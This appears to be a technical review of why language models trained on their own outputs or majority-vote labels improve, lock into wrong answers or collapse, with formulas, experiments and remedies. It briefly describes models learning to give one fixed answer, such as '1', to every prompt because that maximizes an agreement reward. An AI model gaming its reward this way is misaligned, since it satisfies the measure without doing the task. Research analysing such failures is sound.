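*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proves that in linear regression, even a small fixed share of synthetic data, such as 1%, can leave an error that more data never removes. This seems to contradict Hardt's conclusion, but the synthetic data here come from a fixed source that differs from the truth, whereas in Hardt's loop they come from the latest model, which improves every round. If a fixed source like this supplies 10% of the labels, a full refit keeps 10% of that source's error however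 often the trainer repeats it. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves that mixed training with stochastic gradient descent leaves a similar error, and that a two-stage procedure avoids it.

### When the labelling rule distorts the answers

In a loop that discards old data, including a fixed share of outside data in each round keeps sampling noise from building up without limit. Suppose the outside source gives an answer 60% of the time, and each round uses 64 labels, of which 90% on average come from the model. The model's probability for that answer then fluctuates around 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Without outside data, it would drift to 0 or 1. The outside labels can also bring back an answer that has disappeared from the model's samples.

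Systematic errors shift the point where the loop settles. An error that recurs in every round builds up to roughly 1/(1 − λ) times its size, or ten times at λ = 0.9. Without outside data, the faulty filter that deletes 1% of the model's samples of one answer drives that answer's probability to zero. If 10% of the labels come from a source that gives that answer half the time, the probability settles at about 0.48. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds this kind of shift in image-generation methods, where one source of error alone moves the model away from the real data despite a constant supply of fresh samples.

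Sampling temperature has a larger effect. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, study a loop that mixes human data with samples drawn at a chosen temperature. It settles where

π = λτ(π) + (1 − λ)P*,

with τ(π) standing for the model's distribution after the temperature change. With two possible answers, a temperature of 0.8 and 25% outside data, an answer that the outside source gives 60% of the time settles at 0.74.

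Marchi and colleagues also prove how much human data is enough to keep the model near this point when training is imperfect. Under their bound, the error shrinks in proportion to the number of possible outcomes if the ratio of human to synthetic data grows faster than that number to the power 2.5. To meet this condition with a hundred times as many outcomes, the ratio would have to be more than 100,000 times as large. The condition is sufficient but not shown to be necessary, so real systems may need far less human data.

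With majority votes, a small outside share may not be enough at all. Take two possible answers, three-sample votes and outside labels that are always correct. If q is the model's probability of the wrong answer, a full refit changes it to

q′ = λ(3q² − 2q³).

Any fixed point other than q = 0 must satisfy 1 = λ(3q − 2q²), which is possible only when λ is at least 8/9. An outside share above 1/9, or about 11%, therefore corrects any model. With a share of 10%, a model that starts with more than a ⅔ probability of giving the wrong answer settles at a probability of ⅚. If each vote uses a huge number of samples, the outside share must exceed one half to correct every model, because the wrong answer wins every vote while the model's probability of giving it is above ½.

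### What the outside data must be like

By Hardt's theorem, the loop converges to P*, whether or not P* is correct. If a model starts with an average probability of 0.8 for the correct answer, and 10% of its labels come from annotators who, like those in Wen and colleagues' study, are right 60% of the time, repeated full refits would lower that average to 0.62 after 22 rounds.

The outside data must also be independent of the model. If reviewers see the model's answer and always approve it, their labels add no outside data. If they simply approve it half the time, a nominal outside share of 10% is really 5%, and cutting the error tenfold takes 45 rounds instead of 22.

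Labels from another model can count as outside data, depending on where that model's own data come from. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on one another's output. A model that trains only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if the model supplying that data learns only from stable sources. It collapses if any chain of suppliers leads back to a model that receives nothing from a stable source.

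Even correct and independent examples may not be enough if the trainer can't rely on a steady supply. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies a game in which an adversary shows a generator valid strings from a hidden language, mixed with the generator's own earlier outputs. The generator wins if it eventually produces only new, valid strings. For some collections of languages, this replay makes it impossible to guarantee success after a number of examples that depends only on the hidden language. This does not contradict Hardt's result for a fixed share of real examples, because here the adversary controls their order and proportion.

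Outside data must cover every relevant context, because the recursion applies to each one separately. An overall outside share of 10% may mean 19% for common prompts and 1% for rare ones. The error would then take 11 rounds to fall tenfold for the common prompts and 230 rounds for the rare ones. For a prompt with no outside labels, the error never falls unless the model generalizes from other prompts.

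## Why can wrong self-generated labels still improve a model?

Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 without the correct answers. Its majority accuracy, the share of problems on which the most frequent of 64 answers is correct, rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, so at least 94 problems must have switched from a wrong majority to a right one. On average, a single answer from the trained model was right more often than a vote among 64 answers from the original. Training on each question separately should not produce these switches, because majority voting only makes the model more likely to give the answer that already wins the vote.

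Wrong labels can still improve a model partly because they can produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose a model answers a hard question 32 times. Five answers agree on a wrong number, two are correct, and the other 25 are scattered wrong numbers. The vote picks the wrong label, but the 25 scattered answers correctly get a reward of 0, so 78% of the rewards are correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, a hard math competition, only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were.

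Lucky hits reduce the harm a wrong label does on a question, but they don't move the model toward the correct answer. In the example, the update still makes the five matching wrong answers more likely and the two correct ones less likely. If the majority answer to this question later becomes correct, the improvement must have come from training on other questions.

### One update for many questions

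Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that training on one question helps the model answer others because the same parameters produce all its answers. Each training step adds up the gradients from a batch of questions and updates the parameters once. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

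In the first batch for the model Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the analysed questions. Based on the gradients, the majority-vote update was still expected to raise the chance of a correct answer on 82% of these questions.

Majority voting can reinforce some useful habits even when the chosen label is wrong. In this experiment, a response without a readable final answer was excluded from the vote and always got a reward of 0, so even a wrong majority label trained the model to end its responses with a readable answer. This may explain some of the gain on MATH-500. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model on the easiest problems, its responses shrank from about 2,300 tokens to 620 while its accuracy rose from 26% to 71%.

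### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let g be the batch update with correct labels and m the update with majority labels, computed from the same responses. Wilson and colleagues split m into two parts:

m = (1 − s)g + e, with e perpendicular to g.

The number s is the shrinkage, the share of the correct update that is missing when the model trains on majority labels. The vector e is the misdirection, which pushes the model in some other direction. Misdirection is the more serious problem, because shrinkage mostly acts like a lower learning rate. The relative size of the misdirection is R = ‖e‖/‖g‖.

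Whether R is large depends on how vectors add up. If B vectors have typical length v and average alignment ρ (roughly, the mean cosine between pairs), the squared length of their sum is

Bv²(1 + (B − 1)ρ).

When ρ is zero, the vectors partly cancel and the sum grows only as √B, like a random walk. When they share a direction, the sum eventually grows in proportion to B. Only questions with a wrong majority contribute to e. If they make up a share w of the batch, dividing the squared length of their summed errors by that of the correct gradients gives

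R² = w (vₑ²/v_g²) · (1 + (wB − 1)ρₑ)/(1 + (B − 1)ρ_g),

where the subscript e marks the errors and g the correct gradients. Wilson and colleagues conclude that if the errors have no common direction, so that ρₑ = 0, misdirection vanishes as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. If they do share a direction, R never falls below a floor that depends on how strongly they align.

For example, let 30% of the labels be wrong, let both kinds of vector have the same typical length, and let ρ_g be 0.02, close to a value that they measured. The formula then gives these values of R:

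| Questions per batch | Errors with no common direction | Errors as aligned as the correct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Random mistakes in the rewards are the simplest case. If each correct reward r, which is either 0 or 1, is flipped with probability f, its expected value becomes f + (1 − 2f)r. The constant f disappears when the trainer subtracts the group average, so the expected update is (1 − 2f)g, where g is the expected update with correct rewards. With 30% of the rewards flipped, the update still points in the right direction on average but is 40% as large.

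### Measuring the updates

To test this, Wilson and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of several hundred mathematics problems from five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They stored a compressed gradient for every response. Changing the reward only changes the weight of each gradient in the sum, so they could compare many rewards on the same responses.

A plain cosine between two updates would be misleading because most of each gradient is specific to its question. Even two correct-label updates from different sets of questions had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84. The corrected cosine therefore divides the cosine between a majority-vote update and a correct-label update by the geometric mean of each kind's agreement with itself. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it is 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831), or about 1.00. It was 1 within error for all five models, though with much more uncertainty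 for some. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the 95% interval was 0.92 to 1.07.

They then introduced errors into the correct rewards in two ways. One version flipped rewards at random, and the other flipped a similar share by a rule that applied to every question, taking rewards from the longest correct responses and giving them to the shortest incorrect ones. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Sampling error can push an estimate above 1.

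| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Corrected cosine with the correct-label update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20% | 1.01 |
| Random flips | 31% | 1.04 |
| Flips by length | 10% | 0.77 |
| Flips by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31% | −0.13 |

When 31% of the rewards are flipped based on length, the update points slightly away from the correct one. Flipping the same share at random leaves the update's direction unchanged, though this estimate is too noisy for a confidence interval.

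Majority-vote errors resembled the random ones. On Qwen3-4B-Base, their average pairwise cosine was below 0.001, about the same as for a random reward. The average was 0.022 for correct gradients on questions where the majority was right. Confidence rewards did worse because they favour the same kind of response on every question. The self-certainty reward of Zhao and colleagues had a corrected cosine of 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models after an adjustment for response length, but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models.

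### Correct labels still end ahead

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions in the same order, once with each reward. They tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which were in the training data. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Only 3 of the other 68 went from right to wrong. Since the model had trained on almost none of these problems, what it learned from other questions must have corrected its answers.

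On all of MATH-500, however, training on majority votes raised majority accuracy from 74.7% to only 77.2%, while training on correct labels raised it to 84.5%. The average accuracy of single answers improved much more, by about 24 points with majority votes and 26 with correct labels. Majority-vote training thus mainly made the model give its best answers more often. Its gain in majority accuracy was also far smaller than in the experiment by Zuo and colleagues, who used a different model and trained on the test problems themselves.

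Wilson and colleagues don't know exactly why models trained on correct labels end up better. Larger batches did not close the gap. The theory only compares updates to a fixed model, whereas training changes the model and its errors. Over nine steps, the errors shared a small component from one step to the next, and they added up slightly faster than a random walk would but more slowly than the correct gradients.

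The labels must also come from the current model. At step 20, labels from the original model were almost as accurate as current ones, but they produced only 63% of the correct update, while current labels produced 98%. Frozen labels can still be useful, as the comparison in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* showed, and a smaller effective step may be one reason they make training more stable.

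These training runs lasted only 26 steps and used one model from a family that sometimes improves even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Errors matter more in longer runs, where accuracy can collapse. The model can also settle on wrong answers to individual questions while its average accuracy improves. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies this process in detail.

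### Labels that predict one another

Majority voting labels each question separately and lets the questions interact only through the parameters. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method of Wen and colleagues, uses the relations between questions to choose the labels in the first place. It searches for a set of labels with a high score

U = a Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions),

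where a weights the two terms. The first term, mutual predictability, is high when a pretrained model can infer each label from the others. The second uses simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to a problem cannot both be correct. Without the rules, the search can end up giving every example the same label, which is very predictable but useless.

The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
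2. Pick another example, show the model the examples labelled so far, and give the new one the label that the model considers most likely.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

The search can revisit labeled examples, so it can correct early mistakes. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on one task fell only moderately.

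A model might have to label four claims as true or false: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same pair for cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible labellings. Two of them rate good conduct as more harmless in one pair and bad conduct as more harmless in the other, so their labels do not predict one another well. The other two are exact opposites, and each is consistent across both pairs. Only the model's existing understanding of "harmless" makes it more likely to choose the right one.

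Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels. The table compares their accuracy with that of the same models trained on other labels.

| Task | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true? | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (human labels) |

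The larger experiment, with Claude 4 Sonnet, turned the search into a retraining loop. The model labels all the data, and the trainer splits it into parts. For each part, a model trained on the other parts produces new labels, and the process repeats. Because no model relabels an example it has just trained on, an isolated mistake tends to disappear, but a mistake that runs through all the parts can survive. The resulting assistant scored higher than its human-supervised counterpart on chat and safety, but lower on mathematics and code.

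Performance was much worse when Wen and colleagues replaced the ICM labels with randomly corrupted ones of equal accuracy, which seems to contradict the finding that random errors do little harm. But in this test the labels were examples in the model's prompt, at most a few hundred of them. The model had to infer the task from these examples, and random errors obscure the pattern. The errors also couldn't cancel out as they can across a large batch of gradients. ICM's errors, by contrast, probably fit the model's own understanding of the task, which here was close to the truth.

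### Coherence as compression

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers as its joint log probability under a pretrained model:

coherence = Σₙ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1).

ICM's score is closely related, but it predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

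The most coherent set of answers need not contain the most likely answer to each question. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The rest choose mustard or another sauce for burgers, and ketchup or another sauce for fries, with each of the four combinations at 17.5%. Mustard is therefore more popular than mayonnaise on burgers (35% to 30%), and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But the most likely pair is mayonnaise on both, which a majority vote on each question would miss.

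Coherence also measures how well a set of answers compresses, because a set with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to describe. The mayonnaise pair takes 1.7 bits and the mustard and ketchup pair takes 2.5. Choosing the more coherent set is therefore a form of regularization, which penalizes complicated solutions to avoid overfitting.

Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a learner that has correct labels for N randomly chosen questions and balances its accuracy on them against the description length of all its answers. If the full set of correct answers takes L bits to describe under the pretrained model, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

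accuracy ≥ 1 − √((4L + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ))/N).

With 10,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy is about 80% if L is 100 bits and 37% if L is 1,000. At 2,500 bits, the guarantee is useless. For the model to give good answers, the correct answers, taken together, must therefore already be easy for the pretrained model to predict. A related theorem shows that a lower bound on accuracy in the worst cases is highest when the model's distribution over sets of answers is as close as possible to the distribution that generates the correct answers.

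These theorems assume that the learner uses N correct labels, so they do not cover label-free training. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximizing coherence alone has nearly the same effect when the model has already learned from enough relevant labelled data and the number of unlabelled questions is right. They give a heuristic argument for this but no proof. They also point out that a method that maximizes a lower bound on accuracy may not beat its alternatives in practice.

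In one test of the idea, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly answered 100 school mathematics problems, with other answers as examples in the prompt. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 25% to 36% in the best setting. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 46%, but a trainer would need correct answers to know when to stop. Sampling only from prompts built on the latest answers sometimes made the answers collapse into a narrow pattern, so half the sampling used the initial prompt.

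### Which errors survive

Suppose a model forgets to convert minutes to hours in every problem about speed. The wrong answers win the votes, and their gradients point the same way, so a larger batch does not cancel them. The wrong labels can also be predicted from one another. Under both accounts, the mistake should therefore survive unless the model's other knowledge makes the correct conversion more coherent. An occasional slip in multiplication is much easier to correct, because other questions reinforce the right method.

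An isolated false belief, such as a wrong date for an obscure treaty, is harder to classify. It does little harm to other answers, but those answers may not help correct it. Wilson and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate when a trainer keeps returning to the same questions. A wrong date is no obstacle to coherence if the model finds it likely and it contradicts nothing else.

The 90.9% in the table above comes from TruthfulQA, a test built around widely shared misconceptions. On this test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model nearly matched training on correct labels, while the 8-billion-parameter version did somewhat worse. Wilson and colleagues also expect correct labels to help most in fields with such misconceptions, and they cite TruthfulQA. But a misconception can be common among people without being the most coherent answer for a model.

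ICM fails when nothing leads the model to prefer the intended concept. Wen and colleagues tested it on ranking poems by a hidden rule that favoured any poem containing the word "sun", and it did no better than guessing.

A more worrying case is when another concept fits the data better than the truth does. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several label-free methods on such data, including a relative of ICM that needs less compute and repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. In one test, the methods had to pick the correct one of two mathematical solutions, and accuracy fell when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. In another, most methods sorted political statements by political leaning, even though the prompt specified factual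 correctness. Combining several predictors, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only in some cases.

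## How does a model become locked into a wrong answer?

Majority-vote training can lock a model into a wrong answer to one question while it still answers others well. It can also change the parameters shared across questions until the model gives the same answer to all of them. Researchers have observed both outcomes, and separate theories explain them.

### From early success to a single answer

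In the main experiments of *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, the researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the majority-vote reward and another with correct answers. Each step used 16 problems and 32 samples per problem. They trained separately on 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 from past AIME competitions, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection that comes mostly from a competition-training website. They tested the models on other competition problems.

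At first, the copy trained on majority votes and the copy trained on correct answers improved at about the same rate. When trained on MATH or AIME, they reached the same best test accuracy, about twice the base model's. When trained on DAPO, the majority-vote copy's accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the other copy kept improving. The peak was about 75% of the other copy's final accuracy.

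The collapse in test accuracy was not visible in the reward. As accuracy collapsed, agreement among the samples suddenly rose, and the model's output moved sharply away from the base model's. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every prompt with incoherent text followed by the final answer 1. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model, also collapsed on DAPO, and the 7B model collapsed on MATH when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

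When the model trained on DAPO with 16 problems per step, its accuracy peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, about half of one pass through the dataset. So it had seen few problems, if any, more than once when its accuracy began to fall. Repeated votes on the same question can't explain this decline, so training on some problems must have damaged the model's answers to others.

A model earns the highest possible reward if it always answers 1, or if it gives each question its own fixed answer, right or wrong. The researchers suggest that on hard problems, models learn to give the same answer to every question because this is easier than learning the mathematics.

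He and colleagues, whose theorem describes how the majority answer takes over on one question, also tested several rewards based on agreement or confidence. Accuracy rose and then fell with every method. The fall came at different times for different methods, and its timing depended mainly on how well the starting model's confidence matched correctness, not on the training settings. He and colleagues propose using this timing as a quick test of how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with correct answers.

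*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests four label-free methods on five models and six benchmarks. Of the 120 runs, 19 collapsed, including 11 of the 30 that used an entropy reward. Nine of the collapses were on AIME 2025. All four methods failed there for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose initial accuracies were 0.8% and 0.3%, so their votes included almost no correct answers for training to reinforce.

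The damage also extended to problems that the model could sometimes solve. On the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the majority-vote reward lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 39.5% to 10.9%.

### The race between two answers

When two answers to a question start out almost equally likely, a few early votes can decide which one the model ends up giving. Hwang and colleagues study this for multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a single letter. Suppose B and D are nearly tied. Neither has an advantage on average, so chance decides which wins the next vote. The update makes the winner more likely, which helps it win again. Later votes are just as random, but they are less likely to change the leader because the lead has grown. In one simulated example, the lead had changed for the last time in 90% of runs long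 before a typical run settled.

Let Δ be the initial gap between the two leading answers, measured as the difference in their log probabilities. Let h be the effective step size, which combines the learning rate with how strongly the parameters affect this gap. If every answer has its own parameter, Hwang and colleagues prove that, as the steps become small, the probability of the runner-up winning approaches

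P(Z > Δ/(s√h)),

where Z is a standard normal variable and s measures the accumulated randomness of the votes, with early votes counting most. The other answers never win in this limit.

In the simulated example, each vote used eight samples and the runner-up won 30% of the time, which corresponds to Δ/(s√h) = 0.52. With the same initial gap, a step size four times smaller would double this ratio and reduce the runner-up's chance of winning to 15%. A step size four times larger would halve the ratio and raise that chance to 40%. Smaller steps therefore make the initial leader more likely to win, whether or not it is correct.

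In a neural network, the answers share parameters, so an update that changes the probability of one also changes the others. As B and D win votes, training lowers the probabilities of the remaining options. If the network represents B more similarly to those options than it does D, the same updates also limit B's gains. D can then overtake B even though it started slightly behind.

Hwang and colleagues approximate this effect by replacing Δ with Δ + b, where b is the total advantage that the initial leader gains or loses through these side effects. This moves the boundary between starts that favour one answer and starts that favour the other from Δ = 0 to Δ = −b. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the median size of b/(s√h) was 0.73. In the example above, a shift of that size would raise the runner-up's chance from 30% to 58% if it went against the leader, or lower it to 10% if it favoured the leader.

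Researchers tested these predictions on MMLU-Pro with three Qwen and Llama models, using 500 ten-option questions for each model. Before training, they measured how strongly the parameters linked the options and used the result to simulate each run 2,000 times. They then trained the real model on one question at a time until one letter reached 95% probability.

The simulations were better than a logistic model fitted directly to the outcomes at predicting whether the initial leader would win. They reduced the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, by 0.057 to 0.084. The formula without b would have matched the outcomes only if the steps were assumed to be 12 to 40 times larger than they were.

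Training a model on several questions together makes the initially leading answer to each question more likely to lose. In groups of 64 questions, the initially leading answer won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when the questions did not share updates. A change of leading answer can be an improvement, because for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct the leading answer was wrong and the second-place answer was right on 113 of the 500 questions.

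Hwang and colleagues call a question decided once an answer reaches 95%. They continued some of the group runs for 300 steps, and no other answer overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 decided questions. A short calculation suggests why. When an answer has a probability of 95%, eight samples all agree 66% of the time, and the question then produces no update because every sample earns the same reward. A single rival answer with the remaining 5% would win or tie only about one vote in 2,700, and it would need to do so several times to recover.

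This is direct evidence of lock-in, although only for single-letter answers without written reasoning. The runs also had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Hwang and colleagues did not test longer answers or larger models.

### How correct answers disappear

Mathematics problems with written solutions show a similar pattern. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems during majority-vote training. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at or never learned to solve, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the final third.

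The correct answer appeared in 41.1% of the samples while the majority answer kept switching, but in 3.3% after the switching stopped. Lin and colleagues call the early period the "Correct-Answer Extinction Window", because the correct answer is still available then but may soon be too rare for training to recover. This period lasted about the first third of training on MATH-500 and was shorter on harder benchmarks.

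Across three models and two benchmarks, the paper classifies 21.6% of problems as degraded and only 0.7% as newly learned. These shares are hard to reconcile with its accuracy figures. For Llama on MATH-500, it classifies 53.8% of problems as degraded, with an average loss of 63 percentage points. Gains on other problems were far too small to compensate, so overall accuracy should have fallen by about 34 points, but the paper's main results show it rising from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two sets of figures are probably based on different measurements. They support the claim that training harms some answers while average accuracy improves, but not a precise estimate of how many answers it harms.

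Taking more samples per vote does not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues distinguish errors due to chance, where the sampled majority differs from the model's most likely answer, from errors where that most likely answer is itself wrong. More samples make the first kind less likely but the second kind more likely. If there are two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 40% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time with 3 samples, about 87% with 31, and about 98% with 101. The votes alone can't show whether the majority is wrong, because a wrong answer can win by as large a margin as a correct one.

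### Why many questions can collapse together

Whether training collapses to a single answer depends on the number of training questions. He et al. found that training stayed stable with 128 questions or fewer but consistently collapsed with 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains this as a race between parameters that affect one question and parameters that affect all of them.

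In Ding's model, N questions each have two possible answers, A and B. The log-odds of A on question i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + cv.

The parameter uᵢ affects only that question, while v affects every question, as a general preference for a certain number or answer format might. The constant c measures how strong this shared influence is. If p is the probability of A and each vote uses three samples, the average update to a question's log-odds is proportional to

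F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This is positive when A is ahead and negative when B is ahead.

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 62% on half the questions and gives B a probability of 62% on the other half. Their effects on v cancel. If sampling noise then shifts the model slightly towards A on every question, the probability of A rises to about 65% in the first group and the probability of B falls to about 60% in the second. The average push towards A is now 0.067, and the push towards B is 0.047. The difference moves v towards A, which enlarges the original shift.

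This feedback lasts only while the model is undecided on the questions, with its leading answers below about 79% probability. Above that level, each question pushes the model less as confidence in its answer grows, so a small shift towards A corrects itself. The outcome therefore depends on whether the model becomes confident in its separate answers to the questions before the shared drift grows large enough to change them.

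Adding questions favours the drift. Each question's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training, so the questions take longer to settle. The shared parameter receives updates from all of them and moves just as quickly as before. Ding derives the total growth of a small drift during the undecided period as a factor of e^Λ, where

Λ = c²N ln(F*/F₀).

Here F₀ is the initial strength of the push and F* is its maximum, about 0.096. In simulations that included sampling noise, collapse became likely when Λ exceeded about 2.6. With c = 0.1 and a starting probability of 62% for the preferred answers, Λ reaches this value at roughly 510 questions, compared with a simulated threshold of 536.

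The model's initial confidence matters as much as the number of questions. When Ding raised the initial probability of the preferred answers from 54% to 75%, the threshold rose from 189 questions to 8,740. Lower initial confidence may be why Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed sooner on the difficult DAPO problems than on MATH. In simulated runs above the threshold, agreement rose almost to 100% while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the score a model gets by always giving the same answer.

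Ding also tested the theory on a small Transformer that compared the sum of three digits with the sum of three others. In one version, the design of the output forced the answer to reverse whenever the two sets of digits swapped places. This removed any push towards the same answer on every input, and the network never collapsed. Restoring that push made the network collapse, and it did so in almost every run once the push was strong enough. This is good evidence that the shared direction causes this kind of collapse in this network.

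The theory is less reliable as a forecast. In 71% of cases, predictions from the network's initial state were right about whether most runs would collapse, which is no better than always predicting collapse. In one setting, the initial network appeared to be at no risk, but 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the explanation of He and colleagues' results remains a conjecture.

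A small training set prevents this general collapse but doesn't correct individual answers. He and colleagues found that training on a small number of problems stayed stable even when every initial majority answer was wrong, and that reasoning could still improve. A model can stay locked into wrong answers on those problems and get better at others because wrong labels can still produce useful updates for other questions, as in the cancellation of errors described earlier.

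*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* also includes a run on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model soon gave a consistent answer to nearly every problem, and accuracy levelled off without falling. Once all the samples for a problem agreed, training on it barely changed the model. With thousands of problems, new disagreements keep arising, so the model keeps changing.

### Remedies that use no outside data

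Several remedies weaken or interrupt the feedback but still rely entirely on the model's own answers. The table compares their effects with those of ordinary majority-vote training.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from a frozen model | Stable training with comparable accuracy | Labels cannot improve during training |
| Training on the easiest third of DAPO | No collapse in three passes | Leaves out two thirds of the problems |
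| Skipping questions at high risk of lock-in | Average accuracy 1.3 to 2.7 points higher | Skips up to a quarter of the problems at each step |
| Monitoring label changes, with skipping and smaller rewards | Average accuracy 2.1 to 5.1 points higher | Requires several thresholds and weights |

**Frozen labels** are the only remedy in the table that removes the feedback completely, and the trainer runs the votes only once. But the labels keep their original errors no matter how much the model improves.

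**Abstention** means not training on some questions. Training on only the easiest third of DAPO led to about the same accuracy as training on all of DAPO with correct answers. The easiest problems were those on which a large share of the original model's samples agreed, so choosing them required no correct answers. Choosing the problems with correct answers worked similarly.

The model collapsed within one pass through the full set of problems but not during three passes through an easier third, which take the same number of steps. Training on the easier problems therefore at least delayed the collapse. Agreement quickly rose to about 90%, leaving little further training signal, and the researchers expect that longer training could still cause collapse. The selection also keeps any question on which the model is confidently wrong.

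**Monitoring label changes** makes it possible to intervene later, while training is under way. Lin and colleagues track the flip rate, which is the share of recent steps in which a question's majority answer changed. Their method, TTRL-Guard, responds in three ways:

1. While the flip rate is high, it reduces the reward for agreeing with the majority.
2. It gives a small reward to other answers that receive at least a quarter of the votes.
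3. If a question was once contested but now has a large majority, it skips some of the updates on that question.

The monitoring adds little computation because training already produces the votes. The largest relative gain was on AIME 2025, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 15.6% to 24.1%. That is only about ten more correct responses out of 120, since the test used four responses to each of 30 problems. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the method reduced the share of degraded problems from 60.2% to 28.0%, but the doubts about how the paper measures this share also apply here.

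The flip rate measures how stable an answer is, not whether it is correct. If the model gives the same wrong answer from the start, there are no flips to detect. TTRL-Guard slightly reduces the reward on questions that have never been contested, but this slows the reinforcement of correct and incorrect answers alike.

Wang and colleagues instead make updates more cautious when the vote is close. Their method matched or beat the best of three alternatives in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it still collapsed on AIME 2025 for the same two small models. The method also stores the responses to a question once all the samples agree, and trains the model on them again if a later majority disagrees. In one test, this raised accuracy from 56.3% to 58.4%. If the stored answer is wrong, however, training on it again strengthens the lock-in.

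Rewarding variety is not enough either. Ding added a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common across a batch of questions. In the small Transformer, the bonus stopped the network from giving every input the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network learned another rule that produced both answers equally often but was unrelated to the task.

### Remedies that bring in outside data

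Checking the model against a small set of correct answers can show when to stop training. On DAPO, holding out 1% of the problems, about 174, was enough to stop close to peak accuracy. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so the choice of test problems mattered little. The model never trains on the held-out answers, so they help limit the loss of accuracy but don't correct wrong answers the model is already locked into.

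Tool checks can change the labels. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to turn each sampled solution into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the solution's final answer, that solution's vote counts several times, usually five. The answer with the most weighted votes becomes the label.

Suppose 20 samples give a wrong answer and 8 give the correct one, and each solution the check confirms counts as five votes instead of one. If the check confirms five of the correct solutions and none of the wrong ones, the correct answer wins by 28 votes to 20. If it also mistakenly confirms three of the wrong solutions, the wrong answer wins by 32 votes to 28.

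The method beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark tested. The largest relative gain was for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. With 64 samples per question, the checks increased the number of generated tokens by 61% and the training time by 26%. With 16 samples, the method reached 20.0% and used 60% fewer tokens than ordinary voting with 64.

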